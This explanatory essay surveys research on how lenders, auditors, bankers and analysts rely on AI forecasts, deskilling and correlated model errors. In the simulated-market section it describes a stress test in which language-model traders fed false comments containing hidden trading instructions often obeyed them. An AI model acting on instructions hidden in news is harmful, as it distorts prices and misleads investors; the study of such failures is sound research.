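Loan officers at a small-business lender in China's Zhejiang province routinely overrule the company's AI. The company let the AI decide on loans alone from 2021 to mid-2023. It then brought officers back, partly because regulators had capped its interest rates and partly to reach a wider range of borrowers. The AI now recommends whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. An officer interviews the applicant online for about half an hour and makes the decision.

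In *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (2026), Chen, Cheng and colleagues studied 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. They compared the profit on each loan with an estimate of what the company would have earned on the AI's terms.

| Average per loan | AI's terms | Officers' terms |
|---|---|---|
| Credit line | 126,947 yuan | 161,846 yuan |
| Interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
| Term | 16.6 months | 24.6 months |
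| Profit | 12,109 yuan (estimated) | 13,153 yuan |

The officers earned about 9 per cent more profit, but on 27 per cent larger credit lines. Lending more to people who mostly repay raises total profit even if the officer has no insight, and the calculation counts only the interbank interest rate as the cost of the extra money. The officers' average advantage as a share of the amount lent was just 0.2 per cent. On about 43 per cent of the loans, their terms earned less than the AI's would have.

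The officers did better when they had soft information. If an officer's notes mentioned that the borrower's family would help to repay, for example, her advantage over the AI was about 0.5 percentage points higher than on other loans. It was 1 point lower when she and the borrower came from the same province, and 0.7 points lower when she had fallen behind her colleagues in the number of loans approved. These differences are large compared with the average advantage of 0.2 points. Officers can use their discretion to act on what they learn in interviews, but also to do favours or meet targets.

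Chen and colleagues also report algorithm aversion, and one officer told them that officers with more than ten years' experience have better judgement than the model. But their statistical evidence for aversion is weak. One supposed sign is that officers asked for documents the AI had already processed. These requests might show distrust, but they might also be the kind of checking a careful lender wants, and their link with lower profit was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for other factors. The second sign is that officers did worse on borrowers who also had loans elsewhere. But officers usually lent more than the AI recommended, so their results would tend to look worse for any group of borrowers that repays badly, whatever they thought of the AI.

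### What approved loans leave out

The AI had recommended rejecting 61 per cent of the loans in the sample. Nobody can observe what the company would have earned by following that advice. Chen and colleagues therefore assumed that the company would have lent the AI's suggested amount to someone else at the previous month's average rate, and that this person would have repaid just as the actual borrower did.

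Either half of that assumption could be wrong. If the AI can spot bad borrowers, the replacement would have been more likely to repay than assumed, and the estimate understates the AI's performance. If no suitable replacement was available, the money would have earned almost nothing, and the estimate overstates the AI's performance. The researchers tried other assumptions and still found most of the links with soft information and personal ties, though they were often weaker. The officers' small average advantage is more sensitive to the choice of assumption than those links are.

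Records of approved loans can give a misleading picture of an AI's rejections, even when every figure is right. Suppose an AI rejects 100 applicants, 20 of whom would default. An officer interviews them all and approves the 30 who impress her most, and only one of those defaults. If a good loan earns £3,000 and a default costs £60,000, as in the earlier example, she makes 29 × £3,000 − £60,000, or £27,000. In the bank's records, the AI's rejection looks wrong in 29 cases out of 30. But if a manager concluded that such rejections are worthless and approved all 100 applicants, the bank would lose 20 × £60,000 − 80 × £3,000, or £960,000.

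Needless refusals are even harder to find. Suppose another officer turns down 50 applicants whom the AI would have approved, and two of them would have defaulted. She saves the bank £120,000 but costs it £144,000 (48 × £3,000) in lost profit, a net loss of £24,000. The 50 applicants do not appear among the bank's loans, and if they were slightly riskier than average, refusing them improves her default rate.

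The Chinese lender can't check for such mistakes because privacy law stops it from keeping rejected applications. Chen and colleagues argue that this does not affect their comparison. According to the company, officers rarely reject a loan that the AI has approved, so nearly all the missing cases are ones that both rejected, where the officer did not change the outcome. That is a fair defence of the profit figures. But an officer who accepts the AI's mistaken rejection of a creditworthy restaurant owner is overrelying on it. The study can detect overrides that lose money, but it can't detect this kind of overreliance because the rejected applications are missing.

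A lender could find out whether the applicants it normally rejects would have repaid by approving a small random sample of them and accepting some losses. Missing repayment outcomes are less of a problem in the slider experiment because suppliers were randomly assigned more discretion and the researchers compared whole portfolios.

### Investment advice with a banker's name on it

In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) studied both the people who produced advice and the people who used it. They worked with a large German savings bank that was considering offering its customers a new investment, a share in personal loans to strangers. An AI rated the risk of each loan on a seven-step scale. In tests on past loans, its predictions of whether the borrower would default were correct 73 per cent of the time.

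Twenty-seven bankers each assessed ten loans, first alone and then with an AI's risk rating. They had the final say on the advice and earned €10 for a correct recommendation in each of two cases drawn at random. The bankers shifted their assessments towards the AI's ratings but did not simply copy them. Their final recommendation to invest or stay out matched the AI's in 70 per cent of cases.

The bankers' advice was three percentage points less accurate than the AI's alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. With so few bankers, the true difference could be anything from a loss of eight points to a small gain. If they disagreed with the AI in 30 per cent of cases and came out three points behind, they were right in about 45 per cent of the disagreements, slightly worse than chance. This is unsurprising, because they saw the same seven facts about each loan as the AI and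 had never met the borrower. Their reliance was about right in that it did little harm, though they would probably have lost no accuracy by following the AI throughout.

The disagreements don't all reflect distrust. The bankers saw the AI's risk rating but not its recommendation, so two people who agreed that a loan was moderately risky could still differ on whether the interest rate made up for the risk.

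In the second stage, the researchers approached customers in two branches and gave them €100 for each of ten investment decisions. At least a tenth of the customers would receive the result of one decision. Each customer decided alone, then saw advice and decided again. One group was told that the advice came from an AI, and another that it came from a banker working with an AI. A third group received the same advice as the second but was told only about the banker. The analysis covers 130 customers.

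On the four loans where the AI and the banker gave identical advice, customers followed it 79 per cent of the time when they knew a banker was involved and 68 per cent when they thought it came from the AI alone. Over all ten loans, the gap was 15.5 percentage points after adjusting for differences in the advice, and it was wider for riskier loans. Customers who were told only about the banker followed the advice about as often as those who knew she had used an AI.

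The customers therefore do not seem to have expected a banker and an AI to be more accurate together. A follow-up online experiment with 100 people gave consistent results and suggested that the banker's involvement made the advice feel more trustworthy, though the bankers had not made it measurably more accurate.

Customers still gained by following the advice, because it was right on seven of the ten loans. By that standard, customers who dealt with the AI alone had relied on it too little. Yang and colleagues estimate that payoffs were 45 per cent higher when a banker was involved, but they measured payoffs on a logarithmic scale, where a total loss counts very heavily. If the whole effect came from avoiding total losses of €100, it would amount to about €8 per decision. The researchers warn that with a bad model, the same trust in the banker would have cost customers money.

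### Auditors who discount an AI

Underreliance is clearest among auditors. An auditor often has to weigh her own firm's estimate against the client's. In *Man Versus Machine*, Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022) tested whether it matters if the firm's estimate comes from a person or an AI. An earlier version of the study, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, describes the experiment in detail. The participants were 170 auditors from the four largest firms, with an average of four years' experience.

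They read about a bank that had to estimate its allowance for loan losses, the amount it sets aside for loans that borrowers may not repay. The audit firm's evidence suggested that the allowance was too low and that the bank was overstating its earnings by $28 million. The bank also showed signs of bias, because it had used only the two most optimistic of three property price indices to value the buildings that secured its loans.

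Half of the auditors read that their firm's evidence came from its human valuation specialists, and half that it came from its AI system. The evidence and the firm's endorsement of it were the same for both groups. The researchers also varied how the bank had valued the buildings. In one version the bank applied market data uniformly, and in the other it relied on its loan officers' judgement. The table shows the average adjustment the auditors proposed and its share of the $28 million.

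| How the bank valued the buildings | Evidence from a human specialist | Evidence from an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Loan officers' judgement | $22.1 million (79%) | $19.9 million (71%) |
| Uniform use of market data | $19.8 million (71%) | $11.2 million (40%) |

The shares work much like the weight of advice, with the bank's figure as the starting point. When the bank relied on its loan officers, auditors gave contrary evidence about the same weight whether it came from the AI or a specialist, with no significant difference between the two. When the bank's method looked more rigorous, they gave the AI's evidence little more than half the weight they gave a specialist's. That method was no less open to bias, because management could still choose which indices to use. Auditors rated the quality of the bank's evidence more highly when its method was uniform, whichever source had supplied the contrary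 evidence, but they gave that quality more weight when the source was the AI.

The auditors probably trusted the AI too little, rather than the specialists too much, because the bank's estimate showed signs of bias. This is not certain, since nobody knows the correct adjustment. Regulators had criticised auditors for relying too little on human specialists, and worried that they would rely too much on new technology.

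The result is less solid than it looks in the table. The researchers left out 29 auditors who failed a question about the case. When they included these auditors, the finding that the AI's disadvantage depends on the bank's method was no longer statistically significant. Only 4 per cent of the participants had worked with an AI system on an audit, and auditors who use such systems every week may by now treat them differently.

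How an audit firm describes its software can also change how much auditors rely on it. *Reliance on Algorithmic Estimates* (Ulla and Commerford, 2023) reports an experiment in which 100 auditors, with more than seven years' experience on average, assessed an oil and gas company's patent. The company had reduced the patent's value by $13.2 million, and the audit firm's software implied a further reduction of $10.5 million. Some auditors read that the software used fixed rules, and others read that it learned from new data.

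When forecasts of the gas price diverged widely, auditors proposed an average adjustment of $6.6 million on the advice of the learning system and $5.0 million on that of the fixed one. When the forecasts were steadier, the averages were $5.7 million and $6.7 million, a difference that could easily be chance. The evidence for the first difference is also fairly weak, with a p-value of 0.06 in a one-sided test, or about 0.12 in the usual two-sided test.

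A second experiment supports this. The researchers asked 145 business graduates, recruited online, to value the patent themselves before seeing the system's estimate. Those who faced a highly uncertain gas price again moved their valuations further towards the estimate when it came from a learning system than when it came from a fixed one.

Auditors may be right to want a model that adapts when conditions change, but a system described as "learning" is not necessarily accurate. A model that keeps refitting itself can also treat a brief jump in gas prices as a lasting change. Auditors were justified in giving the learning system's estimates extra weight only if its past errors were smaller, and they had no figures on those errors. In the second experiment, the system's estimate was always 20 per cent below the participant's own, so no particular weight could have been correct. Both experiments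 are evidence that the description of a system affects how much auditors rely on it, but neither can show whether they relied on it too much or too little.

### Which way finance professionals err

On the evidence so far, finance professionals who have their own views are more likely to give a model too little weight than too much, and some of their departures from it are useful. But human discretion can also be costly. Chen and colleagues cite work by Jansen, Nguyen and Shams on car loans, in which automated underwriting outperformed human underwriters, partly because the humans had an incentive to underprice loans to win business.

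That conclusion may be partly due to the lack of planted errors in these studies. The participants also had unusually good reasons to think for themselves. The auditors had a competing estimate, the Chinese officers had just interviewed the applicant, and the Colombian loan officers had to explain each case to colleagues. A credit officer with forty files to clear and no opinion about any of them is probably more inclined to defer to the model, but the evidence for that comes mainly from studies of pilots, clinicians and online volunteers.

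Overreliance has not been demonstrated among equity analysts. Researchers do not appear to have published an experiment in which working analysts receive deliberately wrong forecasts and the number they accept is counted. According to PsyPost, a similar test has been run on more than 1,300 Greek teachers, who graded work alongside a wrong score from an AI or a colleague. The closest evidence from analysts' own work is the fall in accuracy after FactSet added its assistant, which looks more like a result of overload than of deference.

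The missing experiment would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could give 100 analysts a model's forecasts for 20 companies each and plant a fault in two of them, such as last year's debts entered as this year's. The analysts would write down their own forecasts first, and a second group would work without the model. Analysts would see a faulty forecast 200 times in total, enough to estimate how often they accept one to within about seven percentage points if the cases were unrelated. Recruiting them would be harder, because analysts' time is expensive and few brokerages would want a study to publish how often their staff miss an error.

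## Effects of long and widespread use: weaker skills and shared errors

The experiments on lenders and auditors lasted one session or a few months, and most studied how individuals or single firms used a model. An analyst who uses a model for ten years may lose the ability to check it. If she and her competitors use the same model, they will tend to make the same mistakes at the same time, so investors can't count on one analyst's error to offset another's.

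### How the ability to check a model fades

An analyst needs a rough idea of what a forecast should be to notice that it is wrong. She develops that idea by making forecasts, seeing the results and working out why hers were wrong. If a model always forecasts first, she still sees the results, but she has no forecast of her own to learn from.

Suppose a credit model makes a serious error in 20 of 1,000 files, and an experienced officer catches 80 per cent of them, so 4 get through. Over the next few years the vendor halves the number of errors to 10. But the officer now rarely assesses a borrower from scratch, so she catches only 40 per cent of the errors and 6 get through. The bank's decisions have got worse even though the model has improved. The bank probably won't notice, because the share of files without an undetected error has fallen only from 99.6 to 99.4 per cent.

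Junior analysts' skills are most at risk. Someone who covered companies for 15 years before the tools arrived can draw on that experience, but a new recruit may never gain it. The financial technology publication Tearsheet points out that entry-level work has traditionally also served as training. Typing a company's accounts into a spreadsheet is dull, but it teaches many analysts which lines tend to move together.

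Chris Churchman, the Goldman Sachs partner who runs the bank's Marquee platform for institutional clients, gave a similar warning in August 2026 on the bank's podcast, *Exchanges*. Cyber Daily's *Goldman Sachs partner warns that AI could erode bankers' reasoning skills* (2026) quotes him on the danger that "we outsource our reasoning to these models, and we have cognitive atrophy". His example was the junior trader who answers clients' requests for prices while a senior trader watches, according to 凤凰网's *高盛合伙人警告：华尔街普及AI或削弱金融从业者思考能力* (2026), a Chinese account of CNBC's report. Goldman could automate that job, but Churchman asked whether it would then still produce senior traders who understand the business. This is one executive's opinion, but it deserves some attention because he co-chairs an AI working group at the bank and has little obvious reason to exaggerate the drawbacks.

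### Evidence on skills

The experiment closest to financial forecasting comes from Frankfurt. In *The Effects of Discontinuing Machine Learning Decision Support*, Bauer, Nofer and colleagues (2022) recruited 291 people in Britain online and had each of them choose between a risky and a safe investment 60 times. Four fictitious experts gave their opinions before each choice. Participants could learn from feedback which experts to believe, but the best expert in a good economy was no better than a coin toss in a bad one. For the first 30 choices, about half of the participants also saw the forecast of a random forest that was right about 85 per cent of the time, and these forecasts then stopped without warning.

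| Share of choices that paid best | First 30 choices | Last 30 choices |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who started with the model | 71.7% | 61.9% |
| Participants who never had it | 60.2% | 65.1% |

People who never had the model improved by 4.9 percentage points. Those who lost access to it did barely better than complete beginners, so using the model seems to have prevented most of the learning. The drop was larger among people who had trusted the forecasts more blindly. Blind trust may stop people learning, or people with little interest in the puzzle may have both trusted the model and learned less.

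The 3.2-point difference in the second half is small, and it is less certain than the reported p-value below 0.01 suggests, because the test appears to treat each person's 30 choices as separate observations. Over all 60 choices, people who started with the model did better, by 66.8 to 62.7 per cent. On these figures, a firm would have to work without its model for more than three and a half times as long as it had worked with it before the lost learning outweighed the gain. Fear of an outage is therefore a poor reason to avoid a model. A more serious worry, which the experiment didn't test, is that people who haven't learned the task can't spot the model's errors while it is running.

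The participants were not employees, and they spent an average of half an hour on a task they had never seen before. Because they had no skill at it to lose, the result is more relevant to new recruits than to experienced staff.

Bauer and colleagues cite earlier research on auditors and accountants who already had the skill. Dowling and colleagues (2008) found that long use of audit support software reduced auditors' knowledge. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues (2018) studied accountants at an IT services company whose software handled the records of fixed assets such as buildings and machines. The accountants had lost some of their skill, which became apparent only when they lost access to the software. These studies are close to finance in subject, but they concern older systems that followed rules written by experts, and the evidence on such systems is mixed. McCall and colleagues (2008), for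 example, found that one such system improved people's performance and led them to develop different knowledge rather than less knowledge.

The best-known evidence on experienced professionals comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the live video of the bowel. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients in the three months before the system was introduced and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients in the three months after. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

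The fall of 6 points is large, but the study didn't assign patients at random, and some of the fall probably has another cause. When the doctors used the AI, they found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, which is also below the earlier rate without it. Unless the AI was harmful even while in use, the patients or the doctors' workload must have changed as well. Endoscopists have to spot a growth while the camera is moving, whereas a credit officer can go back to a balance sheet as often as she likes. Her skill may fade more slowly, or she may take longer to notice that it has faded.

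*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which 52 mostly junior programmers learned an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, without the assistant, the AI group scored 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. The AI group had not finished its tasks significantly faster either. Programmers who asked the assistant to explain things tended to score better than those who had it write the code, but they chose their own approach, so they may have been keener to learn. Learning a software library is fairly similar to learning to build a financial model, so the result is useful to banks, though a quiz on the same day can't show how much a trainee would know after a year.

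*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, by Liu and colleagues, reports experiments with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematics and reading comprehension. After about ten minutes with an AI, people did worse on their own and gave up more often than those who had never had it. People don't forget how to do fractions in ten minutes, so the result is better evidence about willingness to make an effort than about lost skill, and some of the effect may come from annoyance at losing a helpful tool. The result still matters for finance, because checking a model's forecast is tedious and an analyst can give up on it without anyone knowing.

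The evidence that tools keep people from learning a skill is stronger than the evidence that they make people lose one, because the Frankfurt and programming experiments assigned the tool at random and the Polish study did not. None of these studies followed financial analysts over several years of using a forecasting model. If junior analysts fail to learn, their firms lose both a check on the model and a source of the independent estimates that keep errors from accumulating across the market.

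### Why correlated errors leave a floor

Averaging many forecasts works well when their errors are unrelated. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, give the formula for the general case. If N forecasters have the same typical error σ and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, then

variance of the average error = (1 − ρ)σ² ÷ N + ρσ²

Adding forecasters shrinks the first term towards zero but leaves the second unchanged, so the variance cannot fall below ρσ². The formula was derived for traders' orders, but the algebra is the same for earnings forecasts. Suppose each analyst's typical error is 10 cents a share and the average correlation between their errors is 0.5. With 20 analysts, the variance is 0.5 × 100 ÷ 20 + 0.5 × 100, or 52.5, so the typical error of the average forecast is about 7.2 cents.

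| Forecasts averaged | Typical error if unrelated | Typical error at a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 cents | 10.0 cents |
| 2 | 7.1 cents | 8.7 cents |
| 20 | 2.2 cents | 7.2 cents |
| 1,000 | 0.3 cents | 7.1 cents |

At that correlation, a thousand analysts are together about as accurate as two independent ones.

Forecasts with correlated errors also look more reliable than they are. When errors are unrelated, each of many forecasts typically lies about 10 cents from the consensus. At a correlation of 0.9, each typically lies only about 3 cents away, but the consensus itself typically misses the actual figure by about 9.5 cents. An investor who takes close agreement as a sign of certainty will therefore become more confident as rising correlation makes the consensus less accurate.

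When analysts copy a model, their consensus can get better or worse, depending on how correlated their own errors were. Suppose 20 analysts cover the pump maker, each with a typical error of 20 cents, and a model has a typical error of 10 cents. If the analysts' errors are unrelated, their consensus typically misses by about 4.5 cents. If they all switch to the model, each becomes twice as accurate, but the consensus now misses by 10 cents. If the correlation between their own errors is 0.5, however, their consensus misses by about 14.5 cents, and copying the model improves it. Copying helps when the correlation is above about 0.21. The true figure may well be higher than that, because analysts who cover one company are all surprised by the same strike or lost contract.

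Shared errors are probably more dangerous when they extend across companies. The analysts who cover pump makers, supermarkets and airlines used to make partly different mistakes, and a fund that owns 300 stocks relies on those mistakes cancelling out. If the analysts all use the same model, a fault in how it treats inventories, for example, can distort hundreds of forecasts in the same direction.

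Borrowers face a similar problem. If three banks each wrongly refuse 10 per cent of sound applicants and their errors are unrelated, only one sound applicant in 1,000 is refused by all three. If the banks share a model, all three refuse the same one in ten. Ross and colleagues cite a proof by Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) that society can be worse off when everyone adopts the same algorithm, even if it is the most accurate one available.

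### Simulated markets

Ross and colleagues tested how similar language models are by giving seven of them 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each response that followed from the gap between the share's price and its true value. The remainder had a variance of 0.021 for a single model, and averaging many models could not reduce it below 0.010, which implies a correlation of just under 0.5 between models. More capable models were more alike. Models from the same company were not significantly more alike than models from different companies, so a bank may gain little independence by buying from two vendors.

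The link with capability is less certain than it would be with 21 separate observations, because the 21 pairs came from only seven models. The researchers also left in variation between scenarios in recent price movements and analysts' opinions. If two good models both respond sensibly to an analyst's opinion, they count as correlated, although neither has made an error.

The researchers then simulated a market for one share over 100 rounds. The share's true value started at 100, jumped to 120 and later fell to 90. Some traders bought and sold at random, while the others were copies of one language model that received a noisy signal of the true value. As language models made up more of the market, the tracking error (the average distance between the price and the true value) fell steadily. With language models only, it was between 1.3 and 2.1, depending on the model. When the information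 is sound, having all the traders act on it in the same way helps keep the price close to the true value.

In a second version, every model also received eight comments each round, all falsely claiming that the signal overstated the share's value by 25 to 30 per cent. Tracking error rose with the number of language models and reached five to seven times the level in a market of random traders. Every order had pushed the price towards the true value when the comments were harmless, but with the false comments the proportion fell to 68 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

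This test shows what can happen under conditions that make it likely. The comments were unanimous, appeared in every round and included instructions to trade on the lower value, so the test partly measures whether the models obey instructions hidden in the news. The simulated market also had no well-informed trader who ignored the comments and bought the underpriced share. Real markets have such traders, though they may lack the money or patience to correct a large mistake quickly.

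Even when traders use different models, one model can account for most of the orders. Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, simulated markets with five traders from each of three small open models, Llama, Qwen and Mistral. When an announcement of layoffs came with explanatory text, Mistral's share of the orders in that round rose from 17.5 to 57.4 per cent, although it still ran only a third of the traders. The other two models more often held. A regulator who only counted the models in use would have missed this change.

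Mixing the models still helped. After an announcement that a company would issue new shares, in all 30 runs, markets with only Mistral produced only buy orders and markets with only Qwen produced only sell orders. Only 4 of the 30 mixed markets had completely one-sided orders. The three models are small by the standards of late 2026, so the direction of these effects is more informative than their magnitude.

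### Live signals and real order flow

There is less evidence from real markets than from simulations. *Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) collected daily recommendations from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large American-listed stocks, mostly in technology, between February and November 2026. When all three models rated the same stock, they all recommended buying it about 96 or 97 per cent of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96. By the formula 3 ÷ (1 + 2ρ), where ρ is that correlation, the three models are worth 1.03 independent ones. Their majority recommendation was right 59.9 per cent of the time, compared with an expected 64.9 per cent for three independent models of the same individual accuracy.

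Three models that always said "buy" would be right or wrong together and score 1, even if their reasons had nothing in common, so the 0.96 does not show that these models reason alike. The figure also leaves out much of the disagreement, because Zhang did not count "hold" as a recommendation. DeepSeek said "sell" in 27.5 per cent of its recommendations, mostly when at least one of the other models had made none. The study is still good evidence that three "buys" from these models are little more informative than one, at least for technology stocks in a period with a single large sell-off. Because the recommendations were made in one person's system, the study can't show whether anyone moved a price by following them.

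On trading itself, Zhang cites Wang's *Large language models, price discovery, and synchronized trading* (2026), which found that orders in companies that are hard to analyse became more one-sided after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, meaning that the gap between the numbers of buyers and sellers widened. Investors would produce this pattern if they were making the same errors with the same tool, or if they had all understood a difficult filing correctly for the first time. Much else also changed in markets after 2022.

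*Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* reports that prices absorbed information more slowly during ChatGPT outages. This is fairly strong evidence that investors' use of the tool normally helps prices absorb information faster, because nobody chose the timing of the outages based on the stock market. Companies more exposed to ChatGPT also had larger gains in efficiency after its launch, but the gains peaked after about ten and a half months. In the paper's model, such a peak results from correlated errors, which grow as more people adopt the tool. That is plausible, but the spread of rival chatbots or a change in the news might also have caused the peak. The outages are much stronger evidence that ChatGPT helped the market than that its users' shared errors later harmed it.

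Shared strategies harmed markets even before language models existed. *AI Trading* (2026) describes August 2007, when funds with similar quantitative strategies cut their risk at the same time and destabilised the market. Such a fund can lose money even if its model is sound, because other funds are selling the same shares.

### Federal Reserve experiments on herding

Hansen and Lee, two economists in the Federal Reserve system, found evidence to the contrary in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2026). They repeated a 2009 experiment by Cipriani and Guarino, using four language models in place of the original finance professionals. Each trader receives a private signal, correct 70 per cent of the time, about whether an asset is worth 0 or 100, and also sees what earlier traders did. Herding means ignoring the signal and following the crowd.

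In the simpler version, the professionals followed their signals in 46 per cent of decisions and herded in about 5 per cent. The language models followed theirs in 61 per cent on average and never herded, but they differed widely. Llama 3 followed its signal 98 per cent of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Nova Pro did so less often than the professionals, mostly because they traded on one signal and stayed out on the other. In a second version, there was only a 15 per cent chance of any news about the asset. Traders who received a signal knew that there was news, but the market maker, who sets the price, did not. The models followed their signals in 97 per cent of decisions in this version, compared with 51 per cent for the professionals, and again never herded.

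Some of this independence was a failure to use information. In the second version, following the crowd is sometimes profitable, because earlier trades reveal what other people know and the market maker, unsure whether there is news, moves the price too little in response. In one round, the price was 62 after four purchases and one sale. Claude 3.7 Sonnet valued the asset at 70 with a good signal and 30 with a bad one, as if nobody had traded. The correct values were 96 and 83, so it should have bought either way. When Hansen and Lee guided the models towards the most profitable decision, the models herded in 47 per cent of decisions. A bank would presumably give its trading system that kind of guidance. The models were also less rational than the averages suggest. They followed the signal 99 per cent of the time when green meant good news and red meant bad, but only 51 per cent when the researchers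 swapped the colours.

Models can share a bias without copying one another. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) tested fourteen language models in a simulated auction market. They predicted that recent price movements would continue, and they showed the disposition effect, selling winning investments too early and keeping losing ones too long. If they all predict that a rising share will keep rising, they will all buy it. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) adds that agents built on different models can also move together if they defer to one another more under stress.

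The Federal Reserve result and the simulation with false commentary are compatible. Hansen and Lee gave each agent a separate signal, so the models' errors were largely independent, and an agent that trusted its own signal added new information to the market. When a thousand analysts put the same earnings release through the same model, their signals are nearly identical. An agent that trusts its own signal then trades like the others, and a test for herding won't detect it.

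## Ways to present and check forecasts so that errors are caught

Analysts who see a model's forecast before making their own tend to publish something close to it, so one fault in a widely used model can distort forecasts across a market. A firm can change what its screens show, and in what order, within weeks, while getting a better model or more experienced staff may take years. But each change addresses a particular cause of overreliance. For example, hiding a forecast doesn't help an officer who has no time to check it, and more time helps little if the officer doesn't know what information the model already uses.

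### Forecasting before seeing the model

One remedy for anchoring is to hide the model's forecast until the analyst has recorded her own. The pump analyst enters $2.40 and a one-line reason before the screen shows the model's $2.10. Researchers call such devices cognitive forcing functions because they interrupt quick acceptance and make a person think the case through. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" have the same purpose. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested them on AI advice in 2021 and found that they reduced overreliance more than explanations did. However, people often found the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome, and an annoyed analyst can get past this one by entering an arbitrary number.

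Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites a study in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence with an AI's recommendation. Three forcing measures failed to reduce the bias, particularly among participants who do not enjoy effortful thinking, who may well be the people who most need the help.

In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) varied whether American loan specialists saw the application or an AI's score first, and whether they had to estimate the probability of repayment before seeing the second. Neither change systematically affected their decisions. However, only about a tenth of the cases showed the AI's score first, and only about a tenth omitted the estimate, so the test could have missed an effect of a few percentage points.

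Forecasting first gives the firm an independent estimate that a computer can combine with the model's, even if it changes nobody's mind. Flicker (2025) developed a method that corrects managers' demand forecasts for bias and uses them to decide how much stock to order. The method beat both the managers' own orders and the algorithms in eight experiments, according to *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, the editors' overview of 39 papers in the journal *Management Science*.

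A sell-side analyst has to make a forecast anyway, so recording it first takes her only a few minutes. A credit officer with forty files a day would spend two extra hours even at three minutes a file, so she should probably do it only for large loans and a random sample of the rest.

A firm can also show the model's output only to a manager, not to the person doing the work. *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, in which Tian Lu of Arizona State University summarizes his own research, describes an experiment with buyers at a Chinese environmental technology company. Buyers put in more effort when only their managers saw the AI's recommendations. When the buyers saw the recommendations themselves, they put in less effort and costs rose. The arrangement protects the buyer's independence, but a busy manager can still defer to the model.

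### Reasons and lists of inputs

Explanations are meant to help people who would check a model's output but don't know where to look, but a plausible explanation can also persuade someone to accept a wrong answer. For example, a model might recommend approving a restaurant owner's loan because his accounts show three good years. That reason may be true even if he has begun paying his suppliers late, and a loan officer who confirms the three good years may feel that she has checked the recommendation.

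In five studies with 731 participants, cited by *AI Watchdog*, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. A link from a forecast's debt figure to its source line in the accounts would probably meet this condition, because the analyst can compare the two numbers in half a minute. A paragraph about the company's "strong fundamentals" would not, because she would have to redo most of the analysis to check it.

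In the most relevant experiment, conducted at a working lender, Wang, Zhang and Lu had evaluators decide on each loan application alone, then see an algorithm's recommendation and make a final decision (*The Power of Disagreement*, 2025). The experiment's four versions varied whether evaluators had limited or rich information about the applicant and whether they could see the algorithm's reasons.

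In all four versions, the final decisions were better than those made by the algorithm or people alone. Showing reasons for the recommendation increased the benefit of working together when evaluators had rich information, but reduced it when they had limited information. This is probably because an evaluator with few facts has nothing to test a reason against, so the reason can only make the recommendation more persuasive.

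Lu says in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* that the algorithm was already highly accurate and that following it was usually sensible. The gains came from a fairly small number of cases in which evaluators corrected its mistakes. When evaluators could see the algorithm's reasons, they did not override it much more often, but they chose better which recommendations to override. Joint decisions rejected fewer good borrowers without a significant increase in risky approvals. Evaluators who disagreed too much made worse decisions, so the result does not support simply telling bank officers to be more sceptical.

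Evaluators were helped most when a recommendation contradicted the reasons given for it. For example, if an algorithm recommends refusing a shopkeeper a loan and lists a long record of repayment and falling debts as its main reasons, the loan officer can see that something may be wrong without knowing how the algorithm works. Differences between how people and the algorithm generally made decisions led to more disagreement but not to better outcomes.

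The researchers controlled who saw the reasons but not which recommendations were self-contradictory. The self-contradictory ones may have been the algorithm's weakest, which would make any override of them look wise. All the evaluators first decided alone, so the experiment can't show whether reasons would work as well without that step. *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process* summarises a related microlending study by Lu and Zhang that supports the main result. In that study, people reduced defaults below the machine's own level only when they had both extensive information and the machine's explanations.

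A list of the model's inputs is easier to produce than an explanation of each forecast, and it addresses a different cause of error, counting the same evidence twice. In experiments on forecasting demand, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025) found that people who always give an algorithm the same weight follow it too closely when they have useful private information and not closely enough when they have none. Telling them which inputs the algorithm used reduced both mistakes, as *Introduction to the Special Issue* reports.

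### A yes or no instead of a probability

Some people misuse a score because they can't tell how much it should change their minds. Dreyfuss and Hoong tested a simpler signal on 149 loan specialists who averaged 12 years' experience. Each specialist judged ten simplified versions of real loan applications under each of five conditions and earned 10 cents for every correct decision. In three conditions, the screen showed only whether the AI's estimated chance of repayment was above or below a threshold.

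| What the specialist saw with the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.8% |
| The AI's full probability | 69.8% |
| Whether it was above 30% | 68.8% |
| Whether it was above 50% | 73.8% |
| Whether it was above 70% | 66.6% |

The signal at 50 per cent beat the full probability by 4 percentage points and using no AI by 6. The advantage over the full probability was about 3 points after the researchers adjusted for differences between the applications people saw. With the signal, specialists decided each case in 42.6 seconds, about 7 per cent faster than with the full probability.

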